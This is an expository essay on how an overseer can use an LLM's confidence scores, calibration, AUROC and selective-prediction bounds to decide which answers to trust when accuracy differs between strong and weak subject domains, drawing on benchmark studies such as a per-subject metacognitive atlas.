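# Using the accuracy gap between a model's strong and weak domains to decide when to trust it

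## The overseer's problem and the measures used

Large language models answer questions about law, medicine, chemistry, history and many other subjects, but they are far more accurate in some than in others. Their writing gives little sign of the difference. A wrong answer about organic chemistry can be as well organized and confident as a right one about contract law. This creates a problem for the overseer, the person or institution that must decide whether to accept, check or reject a model's output.

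Suppose a company uses one model for both contract law and organic chemistry. Its lawyers have already settled a few hundred contract law questions, so it can use their answers as a key and count the model's errors. For chemistry it has no answer key and no chemist, and the model's answers are equally fluent in both subjects. The company wants to know whether the error count in law, together with any change in the model's confidence between law and chemistry, can help it decide which chemistry answers to accept.

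Reading a model's answer carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against an answer key. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a question, a model's answer and the model's explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants rated the right one higher only about 59 or 60% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Using the same models' internal probabilities raised this to 75 to 78%. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at spotting errors. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are old now, but much of the weakness was probably in the participants, most of whom lacked expertise in the subjects. Bower, Han and colleagues (2024), in *How experts and novices judge other people's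 knowledgeability from language use*, found something similar when people judged other people. Whether a statement was true affected only the most knowledgeable judges, while specific detail impressed judges at every level.

### Accuracy and confidence

A domain is a set of questions that share a subject or kind of task. It can be broad (law) or narrow (virology). Accuracy is the share of a domain's questions that the model answers correctly, so 45 right answers out of 50 is an accuracy of 90%.

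Confidence is the probability given for an answer being right. Researchers obtain it in several ways. Stated confidence is what the model writes when a prompt asks how sure it is, such as "70%". Token-based confidence is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). If a model assigns 0.48 to option B of a multiple-choice question, 0.32 to the other options combined and the rest to other tokens, its confidence in B is 0.48 divided by 0.80, or 60%. Sampled confidence is the share of answers that match when the model is asked the same question repeatedly, so seven matching answers out of ten give 70%.

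These numbers can differ for the same model, so a finding about one kind of confidence may not hold for another. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in their review *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, report that token-based confidence usually separates right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. However, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, often found stated confidence slightly better calibrated in GPT-4o and two Llama models. They also found that a model that reasons in writing may write "the answer should be C" before it gives its final letter, and the probability of that letter is then no longer a fair measure of confidence. Stated confidence is coarse. On one of their tests, chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of cases.

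### Calibration

Confidence is calibrated when it matches the share of answers that are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual example: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration requires this match at every level of confidence, which no finite test can check. Researchers instead sort answers into bins by confidence and compare the averages within each bin. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

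$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, and acc(b) and conf(b) are the accuracy and average confidence in the bin. Suppose a model gives 60 answers a confidence of 0.9 and gets 48 of them right (80%), and gives another 40 answers a confidence of 0.6 and gets 28 right (70%). Accuracy and confidence differ by 0.10 in each bin, so the ECE is 0.10.

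The ECE formula discards the direction of each error. In the example, confidence is too high in one bin and too low in the other. Michael and colleagues therefore also report overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy. A negative value means underconfidence. For these 100 answers, overconfidence is 78% minus 76%, or 2 points, although the ECE is 10 points.

Errors can also cancel across domains, which matters more to an overseer. Suppose a model gives every answer 80% confidence and is right on 70% of mathematics questions and 90% of history questions. Its ECE on an equal mix of the two is zero. In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) report a model with an ECE of 0.02 on five subjects combined and a higher ECE on each subject alone. Someone who asks only about virology is exposed to the model's calibration error on virology, regardless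 of its combined ECE.

### Discrimination

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence; AUROC is how often the bet wins. With r right answers, w wrong answers, and ties counting as half a win:

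$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs won} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{pairs tied}}{r \times w}$$

If two right answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have 0.7 and 0.6, there are four pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Two are wins, one is a loss and one is a tie, so the AUROC is 2.5 divided by 4, or 0.625. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average and a perfect one scores 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them would ruin the calibration of a well-calibrated model without changing its AUROC. Recalibration can likewise improve calibration without changing AUROC. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) tested open models on the same questions in English and 16 African languages. A standard correction cut the ECE in the African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05, but it could not change how the answers ranked by confidence.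 An overseer who accepts answers above some confidence threshold and sends the rest to a person depends on that ranking.

### The accuracy gap and the confidence gap

Call the domain where a model does well the strong domain and the one where it does badly the weak domain. The accuracy gap is accuracy in the strong domain minus accuracy in the weak one. The confidence gap is the same subtraction with average confidence. Writing A for accuracy, C for average confidence and O for overconfidence (C minus A), with s for strong and w for weak:

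$$(A_s - A_w) - (C_s - C_w) = (C_w - A_w) - (C_s - A_s) = O_w - O_s$$

So the accuracy gap minus the confidence gap equals overconfidence in the weak domain minus overconfidence in the strong one. This only rearranges four numbers, but it clarifies what comparing the gaps can reveal. Three invented models illustrate this.

| Model | Accuracy, strong / weak | Average confidence, strong / weak | Accuracy gap | Confidence gap | Overconfidence, strong / weak |
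|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% / 50% | 90% / 55% | 40 points | 35 points | 0 / 5 points |
| Y | 90% / 50% | 92% / 90% | 40 points | 2 points | 2 / 40 points |
| Z | 90% / 50% | 90% / 50% | 40 points | 40 points | 0 / 0 points |

X's gaps differ by 5 points, meaning it is 5 points more overconfident in the weak domain than in the strong one. Y's gaps differ by 38 points (40 minus 2). Real models come close to both patterns. As questions grew harder on one test by Michael and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1's overconfidence barely rose, while Claude Haiku 3's rose by almost as much as its accuracy fell.

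The company with no chemistry answer key can still calculate the confidence gap, because average confidence doesn't require graded answers, but it can't calculate the accuracy gap. It might assume that the model is equally overconfident in both domains and subtract its overconfidence in law from its confidence in chemistry. This gives an estimated chemistry accuracy of 55% for X, which is 5 points too high, and 88% for Y, which is 38 points too high. The error always equals the difference between the two gaps. The company could hardly foresee it from the law results, because X and Y look almost identical there.

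Equal gaps don't guarantee calibration either. If a model has accuracies of 60% in its strong domain and 20% in its weak one, with average confidences of 90% and 50%, its accuracy gap and confidence gap are both 40 points, but it is overconfident by 30 points in each domain.

Model Z gives every answer in the weak domain 50% confidence, and half of those answers are right, so it is perfectly calibrated there. But every pair of right and wrong answers is tied, so its AUROC is 0.5. The overseer can learn from these scores that half the answers are wrong, but not which ones. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to report confidence, warns that a model that always predicts its average accuracy can look well calibrated and still be useless for finding errors.

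Y might be more useful than Z for sorting right answers from wrong ones. Its average of 90% in the weak domain could come from giving 91% to every right answer and 89% to every wrong one. Its AUROC would then be 1, and an overseer with a few graded answers could find the dividing line. But Y would have the same average if it gave 90% to every answer, and its AUROC would then be 0.5, so the average alone can't show how well Y sorts answers.

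### Three questions to keep apart

An overseer therefore has to find out where the model is accurate, whether its confidence is lower where its accuracy is lower, and whether its confidence within the weak domain is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

X, Y and Z have identical accuracy. X and Z lower their confidence in the weak domain, and Y hardly does. Z's confidence fails to sort right answers from wrong ones, while X's and Y's could do so well or badly. In practice, too, accuracy doesn't show how well confidence sorts answers. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026), which covers 33 models, confidence sorted answers best in the subject group with the lowest average accuracy.

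A single AUROC over several domains blurs the last two questions. Suppose Z answers 100 questions in each domain and gives every answer in the strong domain 90%. Over all 200 answers its AUROC is 0.74, which looks respectable, yet inside either domain it is 0.5. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the formula behind this:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

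The weight λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers come from the same group. Z has 8,400 right–wrong pairs. In 3,400 of them, both answers come from the same domain, and these pairs score 0.5. In the other 5,000, the answers come from different domains, and these pairs score 0.9 only because answers in the strong domain have higher confidence and are more often right. The weighted average is 0.74.

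The effect can be larger than this in real data. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports on a predictor that had information about each task's difficulty but none about the attempt in progress. Its AUROC was 0.945 over all tasks and exactly 0.5 within a task. The groups in that study and in Bulut's are single problems rather than subjects, but the arithmetic is the same. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) points out that pooling can even reverse the order of two methods, so that the one with the better overall score is worse within each group. An overseer who wants to pick out the good chemistry answers needs an AUROC computed from chemistry questions alone.

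### Why an accuracy gap does not show pattern-matching

A model may be less accurate in its weak domain simply because the questions there are harder, which would lower anyone's accuracy. A large accuracy gap is therefore not enough to show that the model is merely pattern-matching in that domain, that is, producing text that resembles a correct answer without being able to work the answer out.

Doctors are an obvious comparison. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, interns' mean diagnostic accuracy was 0.65 on easy cases and 0.40 on difficult ones. Their mean confidence rating also fell, from 6.34 to 5.41, but on the difficult cases confidence had almost no relation to accuracy. *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* reports that physicians' median confidence was 8 out of 10 both on cases they solved and on cases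 they got wrong. Experts' skill also varies by subject. Studies cited in *Jack of all trades, master of one*, an article on visual expertise, found that experts on modern cars beat novices at telling modern cars apart but not antique ones, which doesn't make their skill with modern cars any less real.

A confidence gap smaller than the accuracy gap is also weak evidence. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. They are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. The simplest explanation, set out by Michael and colleagues, is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. As questions get harder, accuracy falls more than confidence does, so overconfidence grows. A competent person or model whose confidence tracks accuracy imprecisely would show this effect.

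Poor discrimination in the weak domain may likewise result from harder questions rather than less informative confidence. On one of Grimbly's benchmarks, token-based confidence had an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. On the hardest tenth of the English questions, the English AUROC fell to 0.54, so confidence ranked answers badly even in the models' strong language. When Grimbly compared the languages at equal English difficulty, most of the gap remained, but the models were still less accurate in the African languages at almost every level. Grimbly therefore could not tell whether confidence was less informative in those languages or the questions were harder for the models, even though the questions were translations. Questions from different subjects, such as contract law and organic chemistry, cannot be matched this way, so a raw gap between subjects is even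 weaker evidence that confidence is less informative in one of them.

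## What the mathematics of selective prediction guarantees across domains

An overseer who cannot check every answer can accept those above a confidence threshold and send the rest to a person. The theory of such rules is decades older than language models. The company that uses one model for contract law and organic chemistry can use this theory to set the threshold by formula and to bound the error rate among accepted answers. The formula and the bound depend on conditions that often fail when questions come from a new domain.

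### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow studied the reject option in 1957, for character recognition systems that can decline to classify a character instead of guessing. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for declining and the resulting trade-off between errors and rejections. The rule accepts the most probable answer when its probability exceeds a threshold set by the penalties for errors and rejections.

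Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one costs k points and abstaining scores 0. If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering gains on average

$$p - k(1-p) = p(1+k) - k$$

This is above 0, the score for abstaining, exactly when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

The threshold is 50% if a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, and 90% if it loses nine times as much. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes benchmarks that set the threshold first and use the formula to calculate the penalty. The model would be told to answer only if its confidence is above a stated level t, and would lose t/(1−t) points for each wrong answer, which is 9 points when t is 0.9.

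The formula has no term for the domain. If confidence always equalled the true probability of being right, one threshold would work equally well for law and chemistry. The company also wouldn't need an answer key, because the expected error rate among accepted answers would be one minus their average confidence. Chow, who assumed that these probabilities were known, showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates alone.

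A real model's confidence is only an estimate. Suppose k is 9 and the model gives its chemistry answers 92% confidence but gets half of them wrong. Its confidence implies an average gain of 0.2 points per answer (0.92 − 9 × 0.08), but the actual result is an average loss of 4 points (0.5 − 9 × 0.5). *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off once the probabilities contain errors. It proposes several thresholds, tied to the classes in the data, and reports that they work better on remote-sensing images.

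### The risk-coverage curve

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, dropped the assumption of known probabilities and asked what a system can achieve with a limited number of labelled examples. They describe a selective system by its coverage, the share of questions it answers, and its selective risk, the error rate among those answers. Let g be 1 for a question the system answers and 0 for one it declines, and let ℓ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With E for the average over all questions:

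$$\phi = E[g], \qquad R = \frac{E[\ell g]}{\phi}$$

A system that answers 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 30 of those answers wrong has a coverage φ of 60% and a selective risk R of 5%.

Each threshold gives a coverage and an error rate, and these pairs trace the risk-coverage curve. The curve's shape depends on discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. If discrimination is good, raising the threshold removes mostly errors. If confidence ranks answers at random, raising the threshold lowers coverage but leaves the error rate about the same.

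El-Yaniv and Wiener were especially interested in the end of the curve where the system never errs. A system can achieve this when a finite list of candidate rules contains a perfect one. It answers only where all the rules that fit the examples agree, and the share of questions it declines shrinks as examples accumulate. With infinitely many candidate rules, an error-free system may have to decline every question. This happens under some distributions of questions even for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight boundary.

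It is more realistic to ask for a small error rate with high probability. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) presents a method that searches for the threshold that gives a trained network the most coverage while meeting a target error rate. They tested it on ResNet-50, an image classifier, using ImageNet photographs. The network could answer for 87% of test images with a 20% error target, 65% with a 10% target, 49% with a 5% target and 26% with a 2% target. The chance that the true error rate exceeded the calculated bound was at most one in a thousand.

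### From graded answers to a bound

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, set out a version for language models, and Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *COIN*, use the same kind of bound. The procedure has five steps:

1. Set aside some questions with known answers, run the model on them and grade the results.
2. List K candidate thresholds before looking at the grades.
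3. For each threshold, count the accepted answers (n) and the errors among them (e).
4. Calculate an upper bound b on the true error rate, allowing a probability of δ/K that the bound is too low.
5. Among the thresholds whose bound is within the target, choose the one that accepts the most answers. If there is none, the target is unattainable with this model and this measure of confidence.

The fourth step treats accepted answers like tosses of a biased coin. If the true error rate is R, the number of errors among n accepted answers follows a binomial distribution. The bound is the error rate at which a count of e or fewer errors would have a probability of only δ/K:

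$$\sum_{j=0}^{e}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{j}(1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{K}$$

Suppose 300 graded answers pass a threshold and 6 of them are wrong, an observed error rate of 2%. If the company fixed that threshold in advance and δ is 5%, the upper bound on the true error rate is 3.9%, which meets a 5% target. If the company chose the threshold from ten candidates, the bound rises to 5.1% and misses the target, because testing more thresholds makes it more likely that one has few errors by luck.

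The confidence scores don't have to be calibrated for this to work. They only have to rank answers, because the procedure uses the graded set to choose the threshold. If the ranking is poor or the model is weak, coverage is low or no threshold is acceptable. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, Dong and Shinnou set a 5% error target and repeated the procedure on 100 random splits of the data. Qwen2.5-14B, which got 17% of all questions wrong, could answer 66% of the questions with a 4.4% error rate. Llama-3.1-8B, which got 27% wrong, could answer 39%. For Vicuna-7B, which got 41% wrong, the procedure never found an acceptable threshold.

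The procedure found a threshold for Vicuna-13B in only 14 of the 100 splits, and the average error rate in those splits was 5.5%, above the target. The guarantee covers all runs of the procedure, including those that end without a threshold, so it is weaker for the runs that find one. The test used in the experiments also did not divide δ by K, which made it less strict than the version above.

The proof also requires that future questions come from the same source as the graded ones, with the same mix of subjects and difficulty, and that the model and its settings stay the same. Statisticians call a slightly weaker version of this condition exchangeability. The company's graded contract law questions might meet the condition for next month's contract law questions, but they don't meet it for organic chemistry. Some methods, such as reweighted conformal prediction, try to relax the condition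 by giving more weight to graded questions that resemble the new ones.

### One threshold for two domains

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of tests for domain shift, describe data as a mixture of domains and a shift as a change in the proportions. This makes it easy to see what happens to a bound. If domain d supplies a share q of the questions and has its own coverage φ and selective risk R, the overall selective risk is

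$$R = \frac{\sum_d q_d\,\phi_d\,R_d}{\sum_d q_d\,\phi_d}$$

Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions from a strong domain and 1,000 from a weak one. In the strong domain, 900 answers pass the threshold and 2% of them are wrong. In the weak domain, only 100 pass and 30% of them are wrong. Overall, 18 + 30 = 48 of the 1,000 accepted answers are wrong, or 4.8%. If these are the true long-run rates, the system meets a 5% error target, but someone who asks only about the weak domain gets wrong answers at six times the target rate.

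The next table keeps the threshold and both domains as they are and varies only the mix of 2,000 questions.

| Questions, strong / weak | Accepted, strong / weak | Errors, strong / weak | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 / 500 | 1,350 / 50 | 27 / 15 | 70% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 / 1,000 | 900 / 100 | 18 / 30 | 50% | 4.8% |
| 500 / 1,500 | 450 / 150 | 9 / 45 | 30% | 9.0% |
| 0 / 2,000 | 0 / 200 | 0 / 60 | 10% | 30.0% |

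The system misses the 5% target once weak-domain questions make up more than 52% of the total, only slightly more than in an equal mix. Koh and colleagues call a change in the proportions of familiar domains "subpopulation shift" and a move to domains absent from the training data "domain generalization." The company's move from law to chemistry is domain generalization, since its graded set contains no chemistry.

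The overseer can measure coverage without grading any answers, and a drop in coverage gives some warning. In the table, coverage falls from 50% to 30% as the selective risk rises from 4.8% to 9%. But coverage falls only because the model is less confident in the weak domain. With a model like Y from the first section, whose average confidence hardly changes between domains, coverage might stay the same while errors become much more common.

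The problem in the example is overconfidence in the weak domain. If the threshold is a confidence of 90%, calibrated answers above it would be wrong at most 10% of the time in any domain. The accepted weak-domain answers are wrong 30% of the time, so they are overconfident by at least 20 points.

The same unevenness appears in real data. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested three small language models with one threshold for all questions. When the mix of groups shifted, the system exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) examined conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, here 90%. The sets met that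 target overall, but they contained the right answer for 99% of people aged 18 to 39 and only 82% of those aged 60 or over, the group at highest risk.

### Abstaining can widen the accuracy gap

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that a stricter confidence threshold can make matters worse in a weak domain. They trained standard image and text classifiers on five datasets in which an irrelevant feature often accompanies the right label. In one set of chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss untreated patients. The researchers then raised the threshold and measured accuracy for each combination of label and feature.

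Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the questions raised accuracy in the worst group from 65% to 75%. In the next-worst group it rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, where the task is to identify hair color in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the threshold rose, because the model was more likely to be wrong about those photographs when it was more confident. Results for the worst group were mixed on the other three datasets.

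Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which equals the model's confidence when its answer is right and the negative of that confidence when it is wrong. Abstaining removes the answers with margins nearest zero. They prove that, if the margin's distribution is symmetric and meets a mild condition on its shape, raising the confidence threshold increases accuracy when accuracy without abstention is at least 50% and decreases it otherwise.

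For example, suppose margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both domains, averaging 1 in the strong domain and −0.25 in the weak one. The model is then right on 84% of strong questions and 40% of weak ones. If it answers only when its confidence, the absolute value of the margin, is at least 1, accuracy rises to 96% in the strong domain but falls to 32% in the weak one. Over an equal mix of questions, accuracy among accepted answers still rises from 62% to 71%, so an overseer who looked only at the total would think the stricter threshold had worked.

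This result may not hold in subjects such as law and chemistry, because Jones and colleagues chose datasets on which models were already known to rely on misleading features. A language model that is right on 40% of chemistry questions may still be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, in which case its margins would not be symmetric. If its confidence is calibrated within chemistry, a higher threshold cannot lower its accuracy there. The experiments still show that the overseer has to check this in each domain.

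When Jones and colleagues trained models to minimize the loss in the worst group, the models had similar accuracy on every group before abstaining, and abstaining raised accuracy on all of them. This training requires group labels, and a company that buys access to a finished model usually cannot retrain it.

### Guarantees for each domain

Ideally, a guarantee would hold for every question. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) explains why this can't be achieved without assumptions about the data. For numerical predictions, a method with such a guarantee would have to give intervals of infinite average length. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) therefore aims for guarantees that hold within groups, such as areas of medicine.

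The simplest way to get a guarantee for each domain is to repeat the five steps with that domain's own graded answers. In the two-domain example, the weak domain would get a higher threshold, or none if no threshold met the target. Salem and colleagues used a refined version that set separate thresholds for groups and subgroups. On ARC Challenge, a school science test, it eliminated violations in 500 trials for two of their three models, but coverage fell by 22 to 37 points. On the harder MMLU-Pro, it either declined every question or, with Llama-3.1-8B, still exceeded the limit in the worst group. In the cardiovascular study, separate calibration restored the 90% rate for the oldest patients and raised the share of them referred to a clinician from 59% to 71%.

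The overseer can correct the confidence scores instead of changing the thresholds. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires confidence to be calibrated within every group on a specified list. The motivation was fairness, since a lender's predictions could be right on average for a disadvantaged community and still too low for its creditworthy members. Groups may overlap, so a question can count as chemistry, graduate-level and a calculation at once.

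The multicalibration algorithm looks for a group and a confidence level where the average confidence doesn't match the share of correct answers, shifts those scores, and repeats until no large error remains. If 60% of the chemistry answers with 90% confidence are right, the algorithm lowers their confidence to 60%. Once the scores are multicalibrated, Chow's threshold works in each listed group, apart from the remaining calibration error. The correction barely reduces the overall accuracy of the scores.

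*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) applied multicalibration to language models. A model's overconfidence about academic citations, for example, could cancel out its underconfidence about state capitals in an overall average. Questions to a chatbot rarely come with subject labels, so the paper formed groups by clustering similar questions and by having the model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt. The corrected confidence scores were better calibrated and more accurate than those from existing methods, although the standard algorithm tended to overfit when a group had few graded answers.

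The definition also gives small domains weaker protection. Detommaso and colleagues cap a group's squared calibration error at a fixed tolerance divided by the group's share of the data. A domain with 5% of the questions may therefore have 20 times the squared error allowed for the whole set. A domain with no graded answers gets no protection.

The cost in data depends on how many groups there are and how small they can be. In the original algorithm by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, the number of graded examples grows in proportion to

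$$\frac{\log|C|}{\alpha^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}}$$

where |C| is the number of groups, α the permitted error and γ the share of the data in the smallest group. Adding groups is cheap because only the logarithm counts. Halving the size of the smallest group multiplies the requirement by about 2.8, and halving the permitted error multiplies it by 45. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the best possible method does much better. Halving the error costs about 8 times the data, compared with 4 times for ordinary calibration. For a fixed list of groups the factor is also 4, so a company with a handful of subjects pays mainly for graded answers in each one.

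### How many graded answers a domain needs

To estimate accuracy A within a margin of m with 95% confidence, an overseer needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,A(1-A)}{m^2}$$

graded answers. For an accuracy of 90% and a margin of 3 points, this is about 384. A weak domain needs more, because the variation is largest at 50% accuracy, where the same margin takes 1,067. With 384 graded answers in each domain and accuracies of 90% and 50%, the accuracy gap of 40 points is uncertain by almost 6 points either way.

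Proving that errors are rare also takes hundreds of answers. If none of n accepted answers is wrong, the bound from the five-step procedure (with a single threshold) simplifies to

$$(1-b)^n = 0.05$$

If 300 accepted answers contain no errors, the bound b on the error rate is 0.99%. A single error among the 300 raises it to 1.6%. Salem and colleagues required at least 30 graded answers per group, but even 30 accepted answers without an error would give a bound of 9.5%. Certifying a target close to the true error rate is even harder. In the two-domain example, 48 errors in 1,000 accepted answers give a bound of 6.1%, so a company that knew only those counts could not certify the 5% target.

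Only accepted answers count toward these totals. If 10% of weak-domain answers pass the threshold, a random sample of 3,000 questions yields about 300 accepted answers. But the model's confidence is known before grading, so the company can fix a threshold, run the model on many ungraded questions and pay an expert to grade only the answers that pass.

Detecting that a threshold fails badly is much cheaper than certifying that it works. Suppose the company has 20 accepted chemistry answers graded and abandons the threshold if 4 or more are wrong. If the true error rate is 30%, as in the weak domain above, this check catches the problem 89% of the time. If the true rate is 5%, it raises a false alarm less than 2% of the time. The company would still need to hire a chemist to grade the answers, perhaps for only a day.

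## Benchmark studies of confidence by subject

Benchmarks have answer keys in dozens of subjects, so they allow a broader comparison of confidence than a company can make by grading a day's worth of one model's chemistry answers. Researchers have used them to test whether confidence is less informative in some subjects than in others, and whether it is least informative where accuracy is lowest.

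### An early result and what it averaged over

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four models built by their employer, Anthropic, with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities that the largest model gave to the letters closely matched how often those options were right. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

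The main results combined many subjects. One calibration curve covered every multiple-choice task in BIG Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Another covered MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a test with 57 subjects, and its prompts could include solved examples from any of them. Good calibration on such a mix can hide worse calibration on single subjects, as it did for Meta's LLaMA-65B.

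Kadavath and colleagues compared the BIG Bench tasks one by one and found no noticeable correlation between a model's accuracy on a task and its calibration error, so low accuracy was not a sign of poor calibration. This is compatible with the hard-easy effect, because underconfidence on easy tasks and overconfidence on hard ones both increase calibration error.

They also trained models to estimate, before answering a question, their chance of getting it right. One version was trained only on trivia, and another on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python programming. Neither was trained on the mathematics word problems.

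| Task | AUROC after training on trivia only | AUROC after training on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematics word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The version trained on trivia ranked arithmetic questions very well but story completion questions only a little better than chance. It was often poorly calibrated on the new tasks, mostly because its confidence was too low. Even in arithmetic, its Brier score (the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where lower is better) was 0.194, compared with 0.042 for the other version. With some graded answers to set the threshold, its confidence could still have been used to sort arithmetic questions.

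### The Metacognitive Profile Atlas

The most detailed comparison by subject is Cacioli's Metacognitive Profile Atlas, now in its second version. It tested 33 models, including several generations of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, on 1,500 MMLU questions, 250 from each of six subject groups. The models answered each question in a new conversation, choosing from A to D and then giving a confidence from 0 ("pure guess") to 100 ("certain"). They were not asked to reason first.

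| Subject group | Mean AUROC | Models with their best score here | Models with their worst score here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 15 | 0 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 7 | 5 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 4 | 9 |
| Humanities and comprehension | 0.688 | 4 | 4 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 1 | 8 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 2 | 7 |

Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones best on applied questions, which include law, medicine and accounting. When Cacioli resampled the questions 500 times, the applied group ranked first every time, and formal reasoning and natural science each ranked in the bottom two more than 90% of the time. The order of the groups in between is uncertain. After a correction for 15 comparisons, the applied group was reliably ahead of every group except factual recall, and no other difference was reliable.

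The applied group also had the lowest average accuracy, at 83%, and the humanities group had the highest, at 92%. Confidence was therefore better at finding errors in the weaker domain, despite the 9-point accuracy gap. Low accuracy in a domain doesn't make a model's confidence useless there. However, the range is narrow, and a domain with 83% accuracy is much stronger than one where half the answers are wrong.

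Cacioli suggests that applied questions often depend on a specific fact that the model either knows or doesn't, whereas on a formal problem the model can follow plausible steps to a wrong answer. This is only a hypothesis, because the Atlas contains no data on what happens inside the models.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the widest spread, with an AUROC of 0.889 on applied questions and 0.485, about chance, on natural science. This gap does not show in its overall AUROC of 0.712. But the science score is based on only 7 wrong answers out of 171. The model would get this score if it gave the same top confidence to all 7 wrong answers and to all but 5 of the 164 right ones, because almost every pair of a right and a wrong answer would then be tied.

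If all seven science errors had the same confidence, that would also explain why the 95% interval for the science AUROC is so narrow, from 0.470 to 0.497. The interval comes from resampling the answers, and every resampled error would have that same confidence. Seven errors are too few to rule out that a third of the model's science errors have lower confidence. If a third did, the true AUROC would be about 0.65.

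### How reliable the subject profiles are

The same problem affects most of the Atlas. To see whether a model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses was stable, Cacioli split the questions randomly in half and calculated the six AUROCs from each half. The correlation between the two sets was typically only about 0.16. A model's overall AUROC was far more stable, with a correlation of 0.87 between halves across the 33 models. The Atlas can therefore show which models have informative confidence overall, but it can't reliably show how this varies by subject for a particular model.

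The main reason is a shortage of errors. The Atlas has a median of 20 wrong answers per combination of model and subject group, and 28 of the 198 combinations have fewer than 10. The median 95% interval is 0.20 wide, twice the difference between the best and worst groups. Halving that width would take about four times as many errors, or roughly 1,000 questions per group for a model that gets 8% of them wrong. An overseer would need even more questions to test whether a more accurate model's confidence can be used to identify its errors.

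Cacioli retested one model, GLM-5, on the same 598 questions three months later. The model was right both times or wrong both times on 98.5% of the questions, but its AUROC rose from 0.555 to 0.709 in natural science and from 0.576 to 0.702 in factual recall. The natural science scores were based on only three errors in the first run and four in the second.

The subject groups are also a weak guide to the subjects inside them. How informative a model's confidence was in one subject had an average correlation of 0.17 with how informative it was in another, whether or not the two subjects were in the same group. When Cacioli ranked 47 subjects individually, the applied subjects had an average rank of 19.6, close to the science subjects' 21.1. Formal subjects did worse, at 28.8, but the applied subjects were not significantly ahead of the other two groups combined. The average for natural science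 therefore may not apply to a dataset in a single subject such as organic chemistry.

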